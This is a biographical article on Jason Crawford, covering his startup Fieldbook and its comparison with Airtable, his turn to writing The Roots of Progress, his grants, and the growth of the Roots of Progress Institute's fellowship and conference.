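# Jason Crawford: from software founder to The Roots of Progress

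## Software engineer and startup founder, up to 2018

Jason Crawford writes about the history and philosophy of technological progress. He is the founder and president of the Roots of Progress Institute (RPI), a nonprofit that runs a fellowship for writers and an annual conference. His newsletter has more than 50,000 subscribers, according to RPI's profile, *Jason Crawford*. MIT Press is expected to publish his book, *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, in early 2027, according to The Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*. Before this work, he spent 18 years as a software engineer, engineering manager and startup founder, according to *Jason Crawford*, a short biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He began writing full time in 2019, which would put the start of his software career around 2001.

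Progress studies, the field Crawford writes in, is the study of why living standards, technology and knowledge advance and how to speed that up. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed the name in a 2019 article for The Atlantic, which Cowen excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They argued that progress is understudied and that existing work on it is scattered across many disciplines. Historians of science replied in The Conversation that their own profession has analysed progress for generations. The progress movement is broader and includes the writers, researchers, founders and policy people who want more such progress and argue for it in public. People often confuse the two. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, traced this partly to the Atlantic article,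 since Cowen and Collison wanted both to understand progress and to speed it up. Crawford (2022) treats progress studies as an academic field within the larger movement.

### Amazon, Pelago and Kima Labs

Crawford says on his website that he helped build a biotech supercomputer for D. E. Shaw Research "long ago" and that he managed engineers at Amazon, but he gives no years for either job. He next joined Pelago, a startup run by former Amazon employee Jeff Holden, who recruited him as one of its first staff, according to The Next Web's *Groupon buys HyperPublic, Kima Labs* (2012). Pelago made Whrrl, an early location-based social network.

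Crawford then co-founded Kima Labs in San Francisco with Blake Scholl, who had also worked at Amazon and Pelago. Mergr's *Kima Labs Overview* lists the founding year as 2010, but a deal database listing is weak evidence. Kima made Barcode Hero, an iPhone app for scanning barcodes, and in November 2011 it launched TapBuy, a mobile shopping service, according to Digital Commerce 360. Its backers included SV Angel, Naval Ravikant and The Washington Post Company.

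Groupon, the daily-deals company, bought Kima in February 2012 for an undisclosed price. The Paypers' *Groupon acquires mobile start-up Kima Labs* reported that both apps would close. The Next Web thought the deal looked like a talent acquisition, in which a company buys a startup for its staff and usually ends the product. Holden had by then sold Pelago to Groupon and become its senior vice president of product, so Groupon was buying a team that one of its own executives had hired before. 451 Research's *Groupon diversifies its dealmaking* also describes the company's purchases in those months as mainly a way to get expertise. Crawford lists Groupon among the places where he managed engineers. By mid-2013 he had left and was working on Fieldbook.

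### Fieldbook

In *What happened at Fieldbook*, Crawford (2018) traced the idea for Fieldbook to about 2007. He published the essay on 11 May 2018, the day he announced that the product would close. Most of what outsiders can know about the company's inner workings, including its revenue, hiring and user metrics, comes from his own account in that essay.

He had noticed that companies spent heavily on in-house applications for tracking their work, and that people used a spreadsheet where such an application wasn't worth building. If a firm keeps job candidates in one spreadsheet and interviews in another, someone has to type each candidate's name in both, and a correction in one leaves the other wrong. A relational database stores each candidate once and links every interview record to that entry, but setting one up has usually taken technical skill. Fieldbook's flagship feature, linked sheets,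 let people make those connections in something that looked like a spreadsheet. The uses suggested in BetaList's *Fieldbook* listing ranged from recruiting and sales to inventory and event planning.

Crawford spent the first months talking to people about the spreadsheets they ran their businesses on, showing them demos and revising the demos. By October 2013 he had a concept that they were getting excited about. Ben Bernard joined as co-founder and chief technology officer, and in early 2014 the company raised a small seed round. Ada Cohen came as the first employee. The three built a beta version and ran hundreds of usability tests, in which users had far more trouble grasping the core concepts than the team had expected. Crawford planned to make the underlying model so clear that anyone could pick it up, without dumbing the product down or making it a clunky tool for IT departments. He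 expected this to set Fieldbook apart.

Fieldbook got its first paying customers in 2015. On 4 November that year it launched on Product Hunt, a site where people vote on new products. Product Hunt's *Fieldbook* page shows that it finished first for the day and the week and fourth for the month. Six weeks later the team released an API, which lets other programs read and write Fieldbook's data. Crawford, in *Fieldbook API*, called it the top request from the launch. The launch was a success, though with an audience that enjoys trying new software, and it helped Crawford raise a larger seed round in early 2016, after which he had two years of cash.

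He then quickly hired a head of growth but could not find a designer or another engineer, and recruiting left him less time to manage the product. A major engineering project to fix slow performance for the best customers fell far behind schedule. Activation, the share of new sign-ups who get far enough into a product to make real use of it, was the metric that worried him most. A designer eventually joined, and in 2017 the company launched an ambitious redesign to improve activation, along with a promotion on AppSumo, a marketplace for software deals, to bring in more sign-ups.

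In early 2018, Fieldbook's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, was still under $60,000. Crawford does not break that figure down, but at the $25 a month he gives as the average, $60,000 a year would have come from just 200 customers. At $300 a month, his estimate of what a version sold by salespeople would have had to charge, about 17 customers would have brought in the same amount. When a larger technology company approached him and Bernard about a talent acquisition, they accepted.

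### What Crawford thought went wrong

In his 2018 essay, Crawford blames a mismatch between the product and the way he meant to sell it. Fieldbook was freemium, meaning the basic version was free and customers paid for more. It was also self-service, so people were supposed to sign up, learn the tool and start paying without talking to staff. Dropbox, Trello and Slack had grown this way. But a customer who pays $25 a month brings in $300 a year, and a company that spends much staff time or advertising on winning that customer loses money. People therefore have to be able to understand the product without help.

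Crawford came to believe that Fieldbook was too complex to work as a self-service product. Dropbox is a folder and Slack is a set of chat rooms, but Fieldbook asked people to learn a new way of thinking about their data before they could do what had attracted them to it. The team removed much of the incidental complexity, which comes from clumsy design, but he wrote that they then ran into essential complexity, which is part of the problem itself. The customers he had listened to in 2013 were the ones with the largest and messiest spreadsheets. They had a real problem, but they were the wrong people to design a self-service product around. His advice to his younger self was to find a different problem.

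Setting up the product by hand did help customers start using it, but that approach required a sales business and the $300 price. Fieldbook had tried offering more expensive plans with custom setup, but too few customers bought them. Crawford concluded that a company can't move toward bigger customers gradually and has to make the change all at once. He judged the market for a corporate version to be much smaller and already full of established competitors.

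The essay's other theme is a loop that he calls the flywheel. In a healthy startup, money pays for staff, staff improve the product, a better product brings users, and users bring more money. At Fieldbook the loop ran in reverse. Candidates declined partly because growth was weak, growth was weak because the product still needed work, and that work wasn't getting done because he hadn't hired the team. He had expected investors to ask for strong growth before the next large round, but was surprised that engineers, who could work on self-driving cars or cryptocurrency instead, asked for it too. Keeping costs low helped less than he had hoped, because people also judged the company by its age. He was unsure how to fix these problems, and wondered about higher pay, headhunters, remote staff, a move to San Francisco, and whether a product like this needed a couple of million dollars before it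 was ready to grow.

A year later he had settled on that last guess. In *Missing the light at the end of the tunnel*, Crawford (2019) wrote that he had thought he could build a launchable product for under $1 million, but should have budgeted about $3 million for development alone, all of it spent in private testing before any launch. The market for tools to organize information was mature and included free products from Google, and customers would not accept a rough prototype. Fieldbook had raised less than $750,000 by its Product Hunt launch, so on his revised estimate it launched with at most a quarter of the money it needed.

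The 2019 essay also describes how an error of that size affects judgment. If a project costs a little more than planned, the money runs out with four-fifths of the work done, and the team asks for an extension because everyone can see the end. If the true cost is three to five times the budget, the money runs out with between a fifth and a third of the work done, and nobody can see the end. The founder can't tell whether the project needs more time or will never work, so he starts asking whether anybody wants the product instead of how to improve it. Crawford thinks this happened to him and everyone around him, including investors and job candidates, and that it led to bad decisions. For example, the company launched before the onboarding was ready because the work had dragged on and the next funding round seemed to require a launch. He adds that a project can also fail from too much money,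 which lets a team ignore warning signs for years, as he had seen at the first startup he joined.

In the 2019 essay, he kept his verdict that linked sheets showed relational data to be too hard for self-service customers, but it fits the rest of the essay less well than he acknowledges. If the money covered only a fraction of the work, poor activation is what one would expect from an unfinished product, so it is little evidence for that verdict. By his own argument, someone inside the project could not tell which explanation was right.

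### The comparison with Airtable

Crawford himself compared Fieldbook with Airtable, its closest competitor, which three founders started in 2012 to build nearly the same product. Airtable won. By the end of 2021 investors valued it at $11 billion, and Fortune (2022) counted 300,000 organizations using it. Its valuation has since fallen to about $4 billion on secondary markets in January 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Even so, Airtable's success settles one of the doubts Crawford had while working on Fieldbook, because it shows that the market existed.

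Airtable's history supports Crawford's $3 million figure for the cost of getting to launch. The company raised a $3 million seed round, according to FinSMEs, and then another $7.6 million in June 2015, three months after its public release. But Crawford based the figure partly on Airtable's funding, so the match is not an independent check. Better evidence comes from Airtable's chief executive, Howie Liu, who said in Stanford eCorner's *Building Startups, Fast and Slow* (2021) that he would probably have guessed six to nine months to launch, and that it took almost three years.

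That is an underestimate of calendar time by a factor of at least four, as large as the one Crawford thinks sank Fieldbook, but Airtable survived it. Two things in Liu's account may explain why. For more than a year the founders took no outside money and lived on savings, and Liu says they never committed to a timeline with their investors afterwards. They also split the work into questions they could answer without launching. To find out whether people could understand the interface, they tested a mock-up that had no server and kept its data in the user's browser. To find out whether anyone would move real data in, they built a crude back end and found a nonprofit willing to run its donor and volunteer records on it. They settled another such question every three to five months. A founder who works this way can judge progress without knowing when the product will be finished, which suggests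 that the size of Crawford's error mattered less than his reliance on a launch and a funding round to judge his.

His claim that he launched too early has less support. Fieldbook reached Product Hunt more than two years after he began it, and Airtable took not much longer to reach its public release. Andrew Ofstad, another Airtable co-founder, said in First Round Review's *Airtable's Path to Product-Market Fit* that Airtable spent two years in a private test with about 100 users before opening a beta in 2014, and that it had perhaps waited a bit too long.

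Crawford's 2018 argument about complexity holds up worst. Airtable was relational too, and Tweney (2015), in *Airtable lands $7.6M round to help build simple, extensible database apps*, singled out the ease of connecting tables as something Google Sheets lacked. Its users struggled as Fieldbook's did. Ofstad recalls that for a lot of people the early version "just didn't click", and the company's head of marketing told Vator in 2015 that he expected customers to need some help. Yet people did learn Airtable on their own and pay for it. Liu remembers hiring the first salesperson only in late 2017, when recurring revenue had already reached about $10 million, more than 160 times what Fieldbook had a few months later. Ofstad credits a great deal of iteration, with ready-made templates and small touches such as colored labels that made a row feel like a record. A company with time and money can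 do that work, so the complexity that Crawford saw as a fundamental barrier looks in hindsight more like a large one that could be overcome.

He was right that the two companies presented their products differently. Airtable's 2015 funding announcement, *Democratizing the Database*, promoted spreadsheet simplicity, team collaboration and a good mobile app, which are easier to grasp than linked sheets. It is unclear how much difference this made.

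Pricing deserves more weight than Crawford gave it. He saw a choice between $25 customers who served themselves and $300 customers who needed a salesperson. Airtable charged by the seat, so a team could become a $300 customer without a salesperson if one enthusiastic user invited the others. *Airtable* (Hsu, 2023) gives the price of the Pro plan as $20 a month, at which a team of 15 pays $300. (Those are 2023 prices, so the sum illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about 2016.) Ofstad says the founders set prices with Salesforce in mind rather than Dropbox, because they expected companies to run important processes on the product. Airtable then moved gradually to large corporations, and half its revenue was still self-service in 2021. By Hsu's count, about 80% of the Fortune 100 now pay for it. So a gradual move to corporate customers was possible, at least for a company that already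 had users inside those firms, and the corporate market was bigger than Crawford judged.

Liu agrees that good people are hard to attract without traction and wishes he had hired more aggressively at the start. Ofstad disagrees about the early years, when he thinks more engineers would only have made the foundations harder to change. If he is right, Fieldbook's small team was no handicap until about the time of its launch. After that, Airtable's lead helped it pull further ahead. Airtable had hired a Facebook marketing director by June 2015, five months before Fieldbook appeared on Product Hunt. In March 2018 it raised another $52 million, according to a Business Insider report excerpted by the blogger pbokelly (2018) in *Airtable CEO Howie Liu interview on getting $52 million in funding*. Fieldbook announced its closure two months later.

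This comparison covers only two companies, and the evidence about Airtable comes mostly from its founders looking back on a success. It can't separate the effect of money from that of skill or luck. Still, it favors Crawford's 2019 view that he had run short of time and money over his 2018 view that he had picked the wrong problem.

### Flexport

The buyer was Flexport, a freight forwarder, which arranges the shipping of other firms' goods. Flexport (2018) announced on 30 May that it had acquired Fieldbook's "three-person team" of Crawford, Bernard and Cohen, the three who had built the first beta in 2014. Flexport had heard of them through personal contacts and interviewed each one separately. It had more than 50 engineering jobs open at the time, and it praised the interface and architecture that such a small team had managed to build.

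Crawford was to lead a second engineering team for full-container ocean freight, starting with the eastbound route across the Pacific. Flexport ranked among the top 20 forwarders on that route and wanted to be first. The announcement describes a plan, and Crawford's own site adds only his title, engineering manager. He left in 2019 to write full time about progress. He had begun reading about the subject in early 2017, he told Brown Political Review's *BPR Interviews*, while he was still running Fieldbook.

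## From reading notes to full-time writing, 2017 to 2021

The Roots of Progress began as a reading list. In 2020 Crawford explained in Brown Political Review's *Jason Crawford on Studying Human Progress* that he had wanted to re-examine the foundations of his worldview. When he asked himself why he cared about certain political and moral questions, he kept coming back to how much human life had improved in the past couple of centuries, and he wanted to know how that had happened. One of the first books he read was *A Culture of Growth* by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, which describes how Europeans in the 1500s and 1600s gave up the belief that the ancients knew everything worth knowing. Crawford later wrote in The Roots of Progress that the book had, in a way, started the project.

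Crawford described his motive a little differently in December 2020, when he took questions on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In *AMA*, he wrote that he had studied progress to "better ground and validate" his ideas about knowledge and morality. Unlike re-examining a belief, validating it leaves little room for finding it wrong. Crawford was already convinced that progress was a great achievement when he started, and he has been open about wanting readers to appreciate it as well as understand it.

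Crawford's early posts were little more than research notes, and he says he didn't care how many people read them. In *What causes progress?*, a 2021 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he listed the questions behind them: which discoveries and inventions raised living standards, why they took so long to arrive, and how to keep more of them coming.

### How he studied a technology

Crawford divides progress into technology and industry, science and knowledge, and government and society. In the early years he wrote mostly about technology. He split it into fields such as energy, food and transportation, then picked a narrow subject such as steel and tried to learn how it worked, what its early makers struggled with, and which breakthroughs made it better or cheaper. His posts on iron cover the first smelting, the blacksmiths and cheap modern steel. He told Brown Political Review that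 he wanted to be able to look at any manufactured object and know what problem it solved. Central heating, for example, solved the problem of burning wood or coal inside the house, often without a chimney.

While writing about the contest between Edison's direct current and Westinghouse's alternating current, Crawford tried to derive why alternating current was cheaper to send over long distances, but he got confused and had to look it up on Wikipedia and a physics forum. He also took classes in weaving, spinning and blacksmithing. He did not understand the handloom until he used one, and the thread he spun was so lumpy that he would not have wanted cloth made from it.

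Sometimes the numbers surprised him. In mortality figures for a 2020 essay on sanitation, he found that deaths from infectious disease had been falling for decades before vaccines or antibiotics were in wide use. Histories of infectious disease had led him to give those two most of the credit for the decline. He concluded that the most likely cause was sanitation, broadly defined to include clean water, sewers, insect control, pasteurized milk and handwashing, though he acknowledged other possible explanations.

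### The bicycle essay

Crawford published the essay that first brought him a large audience on 13 July 2019. He asked why nobody had built a bicycle before the 1800s, since it is a simple machine and takes no science to invent (Crawford, 2019). He began with the explanations he had found by asking people on Twitter and reading a discussion on Quora.

Crawford argued that bad roads couldn't be the main reason the bicycle came so late, because people rode early bicycles on dirt roads and sidewalks, and roads improved only after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists demanded it. Competition from horses didn't explain the delay either, since a horse cost more to buy and keep, and inventors had been trying to do without horses for centuries. Materials seemed a more promising explanation, because a good bicycle needs precise chains and light wheels. Poor metalworking could explain why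 nobody had a good bicycle in 1500, but an inventor could still have built a crude one with a wooden frame and no gears.

Crawford then described how, for about 400 years, people who wanted a human-powered vehicle designed carriages. The Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described one in the early 1400s, with four wheels that the driver turned by pulling a loop of rope. A design in a French book of 1696 needed one person to steer and another to step up and down on treadles. Inventors built a few such machines, which were presumably too heavy to be practical.

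Karl von Drais, a baron who managed forests in Baden, also started with four wheels, in 1813. Four years later he tried two. His wooden machine had no pedals, so the rider pushed off the ground with his feet and could reach 12 miles an hour. By the 1860s French makers had attached pedals to the front wheel. These bicycles had no gears, so the only way to make them faster was to make that wheel bigger. This led to the penny-farthing of about 1870, which threw its rider over the front if it stopped suddenly. In 1885 John Starley sold the first successful bicycle with a chain between the pedals and the wheel, and in 1888 John Dunlop introduced inflatable tires.

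Crawford concluded from this that the right design was not obvious, since inventors had spent centuries copying the carriage instead of the horse, and that better materials and manufacturing were probably necessary before anyone could sell bicycles in large numbers. But neither point explains why the Romans, who built water mills, never tried a wooden two-wheeler, so he turned to economics and culture. A society needs some surplus wealth before it has people like Drais with time to tinker, and customers with money for things other than food and shelter. It also needs people who consider inventing something in the first place, which the historian Anton Howes believes is rarer than we assume.

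Crawford has less evidence for his deeper explanations. He took the design history from an excerpt of David Herlihy's book *Bicycle*, two articles and many Wikipedia pages, which is adequate for a sequence of well-known machines. His argument about materials is an inference, as he says, and part of it fits badly with his own dates. He thinks inflatable tires were crucial, but Starley's bicycle was a commercial success three years before Dunlop introduced them.

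For the economic and cultural explanation, he relied on analogies with other simple inventions that came late. His best example, borrowed from Howes, is the flying shuttle. In 1733 John Kay sped up weaving, a craft about 5,000 years old, by adding some wood and string. Kay worked on wool, which had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages, and had no special incentive to improve it. The example therefore supports the cultural explanation much better than the economic one. The essay has no income figures and doesn't compare richer and poorer countries, so it can't show that a society had to reach a certain level of wealth first. Crawford didn't claim to have settled this, and called it a major future project for the blog.

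### The turn of 2019

In July 2019, Crawford had about 50 email subscribers and a couple of hundred Twitter followers, according to *Taking the plunge* (Crawford, 2019). The bicycle essay then reached the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing forum popular with programmers, and spread from there. A couple of weeks later, The Atlantic published Cowen and Collison's article, which gave Crawford a name for what he was already doing and introduced him to other people who had been interested in the same questions without knowing about each other.

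The blog was about two and a half years old when the article appeared. Short histories of the field can obscure this order. In *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the article as coming first and Crawford as stepping up to lead the effort later in 2019. Crawford did take on a leading role after the article, but he had already chosen his subject and method without it.

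In September he left Flexport. He had no new startup idea, so he began his first job search in twelve years and talked to many startups. That same month he published the essay *Progress studies as a moral imperative* (Crawford, 2019), in which he argued that progress is not automatic and that people have to understand its causes to protect it. As the interviews went on, he realized that he would rather work on progress studies.

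He announced on 28 October that he would write full time. The decision frightened him because he had thought of himself as a technical founder for about 25 years and had always assumed he would start another company if Fieldbook failed. His readership was also still small. In The Roots of Progress' *Going full-time*, he wrote that his audience had grown more than tenfold in a few months, but that ten times 50 email subscribers is only 500. He thanked Cowen and Collison for encouraging him personally and said he would name his financial supporters later.

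### The first objections to the field

When Crawford joined the field, critics were already disputing whether it was needed. Historians had answered the Atlantic article in The Conversation, and Lady Science, a magazine about the history of science, ran a more scornful reply, *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds*, which ridiculed the claim that progress is understudied. Alexander recalls a similar complaint that business schools already studied innovation. The economist Diane Coyle (2019) was more sympathetic. She described a flurry of indignation among academics, many of whom pointed to the vast existing literature, but she thought that crucial questions about economic progress were still unanswered, since every country would be doing better if economists knew how economies develop.

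Cowen and Collison had anticipated the objection with their point about scattered research, but they also wanted the new field to have a different purpose. Clifford, in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, quotes their hope for something "closer to medicine than biology", meaning that researchers would recommend what to do as well as describe what happened. Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019) adopted the same aim and judged the effort worthwhile even if it produced an inexact science.

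Alexander wrote in 2024, after the field's first conference, that the objections had failed. He compared progress studies to gender studies, where scholarship forms the core of a network of researchers, activists and journalists who want to change something. This is a good explanation of why the field survived, but if the network and the goal are what's new, the historians who criticized the field were right that its subject wasn't new.

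Crawford's bicycle essay depends on Herlihy, Howes and Mokyr and contains no archival research of his own. He contributed a good question and a readership of programmers, most of whom had probably never opened a book on economic history. At this stage, he came closest to proposing a remedy in the Brown Political Review interview, where he observed that inventors of important technologies had often stalled for years because nobody would fund them. He suspected that venture capital, government science grants and philanthropy still leave gaps today, but he presented this as something to investigate and did not propose a solution.

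### Grants and contracts

Crawford (2020) published a list of his sources of income in May 2020, and the funders' own records confirm most of the grants. The first grant he named came from Emergent Ventures, a program that Cowen runs at the Mercatus Center. The program is meant to let a benefactor quickly write a check to someone who impresses them with a good idea. It had raised more than $4.25 million by May 2019, including $1 million from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen’s Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019). Crawford's grant came from a portion for progress studies. He did not say how much he received.

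Three more grants followed in late 2019, totaling $120,000. The largest was $75,000 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Its grant page is undated, but Crawford places the award in late 2019, and the foundation lists it near grants labeled 2019 and January 2020. The foundation said it made the grant because explaining how progress happened in the past could improve public debate about which causes to prioritize. Holden Karnofsky investigated the grant, and Crawford reviewed the page before the foundation published it.

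The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, paid $25,000 to Crawford, an advocate of faster progress, on 22 November. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the decision, thought most catastrophic risks resulted from badly controlled new technologies, so he wanted to know what had caused technological progress and how well people had controlled it (Habryka, 2019). He also thought Crawford had a good chance of becoming a highly influential public writer, and that contact between Crawford and researchers on catastrophic risk could be valuable.

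The last $20,000 came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Mercatus Center. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists Habryka among the six people who advised on that round, so the two smaller grants may not have been independent judgments of Crawford's work. Tallinn gave another $21,000 in the second half of 2020, according to the fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

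Crawford also began consulting part-time on contract in November 2019, advising on technology for Our World in Data, a nonprofit based in Oxford that publishes data on global living standards. In 2020 he was helping it hire software engineers and designers, so some of his income still came from his old career in software.

His other contract was for a high school course, Progress Studies for Young Scholars, which he created with Higher Ground Education and the Academy of Thought and Industry. It opened in June 2020 as an online summer program in the history of technology. Crawford wrote the curriculum and taught the first group, and other instructors taught the later ones. The academy then began adding the material to its regular history program. He also turned the course into a study group for adults, which met weekly from September to December with guests such as the economist Robert Gordon.

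### The first full year

In a year-end review for The Roots of Progress, Crawford counted 47 articles and more than 64,000 words in 2020, about 50% more than in 2019, when he had held a job for most of the year. He had expected to write a lot more, but teaching his course, giving talks and doing about 30 interviews for podcasts and other outlets took up the time. But preparing the course forced him to put the whole history of technology in order, and by December he had a book proposal.

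He also moved from reading mainly histories of particular technologies to reading economic history and general theories of progress, partly because people had started to treat him as an expert and he needed to know what the other experts thought. From June to October he interviewed many of them, including Mokyr and the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, for a series called *The Torch of Progress*. He admits that he skimmed parts of some books to be ready in time.

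By the end of 2020 he had almost 3,000 email subscribers and more than 13,000 Twitter followers, by his own count. Only 87 people supported him on Patreon, a site where readers pledge regular payments. He still lived mostly on grants, although he wanted more of his income to come from readers. He planned to finish the curriculum in 2021 and then concentrate on the book. He also launched The Roots of Progress as a nonprofit in August 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can a philosophy of progress make more possible?* (2021), published the following month.

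## Building the Roots of Progress Institute, 2021 to 2026

At first the nonprofit was mainly a way to pay for Crawford's own work. He announced it on The Roots of Progress a few months after its founding in May 2021, and said its mission was to establish a new philosophy of progress for the 21st century. Earlier grants had supported only him, but he now had enough money to hire help and sponsor programs. His fundraising goal for the first year was $500,000, and donors including the brothers Patrick and John Collison had already given more than half of it.

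One priority was to produce more writing on the history and philosophy of progress, beginning with his own book, which the nonprofit sponsored. The other was to build up the network of people interested in progress, though he had no specific plans to announce yet.

Crawford chose his board of directors from his strongest supporters. Ray Girn ran Higher Ground Education, which had commissioned his high school course, and Anil Varanasi ran the technology company Meter. Cowen and Patrick Collison, who had advised Crawford informally since he first thought of writing full time, became formal advisers. Small charities often start this way, but it meant that the people overseeing and advising Crawford already agreed with him, and some of them had paid him. As of November 2026, the Roots of Progress Institute's *About* page lists the same two advisers but doesn't name any directors.

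### From one writer to a staff

By early 2022, Crawford thought the mission had more support than he should spend on his own research alone. He spent much of that year planning a larger institute (Crawford, 2022). Cowen's advice helped him settle on a first project, a fellowship that would give ambitious writers money, coaching, publicity and introductions. He hoped that in ten years it would have hundreds of alumni, who would have published "shelves full of new books".

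The Progress Forum, a website where people discuss essays and drafts about progress, launched the same year. It runs on software from LessWrong, an older forum with many members who worry about the risks of AI. Crawford thanked several people for their help with the site, including Oliver Habryka, who had written up one of Crawford's 2019 grants.

Crawford hired Heike Larson, whom he had known for many years, as the institute's chief executive. She had spent 15 years as a vice president in industries from education to aircraft manufacturing, and had most recently led a team making short educational videos for children. Crawford's *Announcing the incoming CEO for The Roots of Progress* (2022) set out how they would divide the work. Larson would take over all management and programs, starting with the fellowship and the hiring and fundraising it needed. Crawford would remain president and spokesman,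 help choose and develop the writers, and spend most of his time on research, writing and speaking.

That arrangement lasted about half a year. Larson started in January 2023 and became vice president of programs in June, for personal and health reasons, according to The Roots of Progress' *2023 in review*. She still designed and ran the first fellowship that year. Crawford wrote more words than in any previous year, but felt the fellowship and fundraising had distracted him. He called the lack of time for his book his biggest disappointment of 2023, though he also blamed a slow search for a publisher.

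By the end of 2025, other people were running the programs. In *2025 in review*, Crawford (2025) said the best part was not having to run any of them himself, and credited Larson and three colleagues with the work "from design to execution". A year later RPI listed eight people besides Crawford, none with the title of chief executive. They included a head of content, an editor, two event managers and a director of education.

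Fundraising was part of Larson's original job, but it returned to Crawford. In 2023 he hosted private dinners in San Francisco, New York, Boston and Washington, mostly to raise money, and invited readers who could give $10,000 or more to get in touch. RPI advertised for a fundraiser in 2026. According to the *Development Manager* listing, Crawford would be the public face and main contact for donors, while the new employee would track prospects and follow up.

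RPI gets most of its money from donations. It also sells newsletter subscriptions, conference tickets and conference sponsorships, with sponsorships priced from $5,000 to $150,000 in 2026. These prices and the $500,000 goal give little indication of how much it raises or spends in a year. Its annual tax returns, which US charities must make public, are a better source for its income and costs than its own announcements.

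### The Blog-Building Intensive

The fellowship that Crawford planned in 2022 opened the following July as the Blog-Building Intensive. The 2026 program is a ten-week online course that takes 10 to 15 hours a week, according to RPI's *Announcing the 2026 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive*. Each fellow starts or relaunches a blog and publishes four essays, one every other week. A professional editor, RPI's staff and the other fellows comment on each essay. Fellows also meet established writers and researchers, such as Cowen and the biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt, and, for the first time, attend a three-day retreat in Pennsylvania. Tuition is free, and RPI pays for the retreat and gives each fellow a conference ticket. The announcement doesn't mention a stipend, although Crawford's 2022 plan included money for fellows.

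Anyone with some writing samples can apply, even without a long record of publication. RPI says that successful fellows have often been experts who needed help explaining their subject to the public. For 10 to 15 of the places in 2026, it preferred people writing about either "security and resilience", which covers dangers such as engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, or "human talent and potential", which covers education, immigration and falling birth rates.

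| Cohort | Applications | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | almost 500 | 19 |
| 2024 | several hundred | 24 |
| 2025 | several hundred | 31 |
| 2026 | about 400 | 41 to 43 |

The 2024 number comes from subtracting the 2023 and 2025 cohorts from the 74 fellows RPI had by the end of 2025. RPI has published three numbers for 2026: 42 in *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (2026), 43 on the page for *The Roots of Progress Fellowship*, and 41 in the post's subtitle in the archive of The Roots of Progress. About 116 people have now joined the program. It has also become easier to get into, since RPI accepted about 4% of applicants in 2023 and about 10% in 2026.

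At this rate, Crawford will have the hundreds of alumni he wanted well before his ten years are up, but the shelves of books will take much longer. The only book by a fellow that he mentioned in his 2025 review was about reviving the American defense industry. Madeline Hart wrote it with the chief technology officer of Palantir, a defense and data company.

### How much credit the fellowship deserves

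RPI says its first 74 fellows have published more than 1,500 essays and reach more than 150,000 subscribers. That averages about 20 essays and 2,000 subscribers per fellow, but a few popular writers could account for most of the subscribers, and some of those writers may have had large audiences before they joined. RPI also cites fellows' articles in The New York Times, The Atlantic and other well-known publications, but many members of the first cohort had already written for mainstream outlets when they applied.

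The claims about Dean Ball, a former fellow, would matter most. Crawford wrote that Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and RPI's 2026 announcement says he helped write AI policy for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both statements come from the organization that benefits from them. Even if both are true, they show only that RPI picked someone who later had influence. People get such jobs because of their expertise, contacts and politics, most of which a writing course is unlikely to supply. The course could have helped if it made Ball's writing better or more widely read and the officials who hired him knew him through that writing. RPI's announcements don't say whether this happened.

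The same problem applies to Crawford's claim that Ryan Puzycki, another fellow, helped Austin legalize apartment buildings with a single staircase. Allowing a single staircase makes it easier to build apartments on small lots, and housing campaigners in many cities want this change. A change to a city's building rules usually has many supporters, so "helped" could mean anything from leading the campaign to writing in favor of it.

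RPI chooses people who already look likely to succeed, so some of them would have succeeded without its help. Many members of the 2026 cohort already have established careers. Deena Mousa leads grantmaking on AI, global health and economic growth at the foundation Coefficient Giving and has written for The Economist. Morgan Livingston had worked on AI and science policy in the Senate and the White House. If either shapes a major policy in 2028, RPI will be able to list it as an alumna's achievement, regardless of how much she learned in the ten-week program.

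When RPI began, it asked the narrower question of whether there was enough talent "worth accelerating". Hundreds of good applications are decent evidence that there was, but they are no evidence that the program accelerates anyone.

Some evidence from the first program is more persuasive. Several fellows who had written only for employers or other publications started newsletters under their own names. They also asked to keep their weekly group call, and RPI continued it indefinitely. On average they wrote more than twice as much during the program as they had earlier in the year, but people who sign up for a writing course with deadlines will write more while it lasts. It would be more useful to know how much they were writing a year later.

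RPI could get a reasonable estimate of what its fellowship adds by comparing the applicants who just got in with those who just missed a place. The two groups are probably similar, since Crawford wrote in 2023 that RPI had turned down many qualified applicants and that such choices are subjective and prone to error. RPI could compare how much each group published, how many readers they gained and what jobs they took, then weigh the difference against the cost of each place.

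### The Progress Conference

RPI held its first conference in 2024 at Lighthaven, a group of old houses around a garden in Berkeley, California. Well over 200 people came, according to RPI's *Progress Conference 2024*. The keynote speakers were Patrick Collison, Cowen, Crawford and the psychologist Steven Pinker. RPI invites most guests directly, and more than 300 people applied for about 25 open places that year.

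The second conference ran from 16 to 19 October 2025 and drew more than 350 people. It had sold out in June, with hundreds more on the waiting list. RPI's *Progress Conference 2025* lists keynote speakers including Sam Altman of OpenAI; Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office; and Blake Scholl, Crawford's former co-founder, who now runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic. Separate series of talks covered AI, turning policy ideas into law, longer lives, and industries such as defense and manufacturing.

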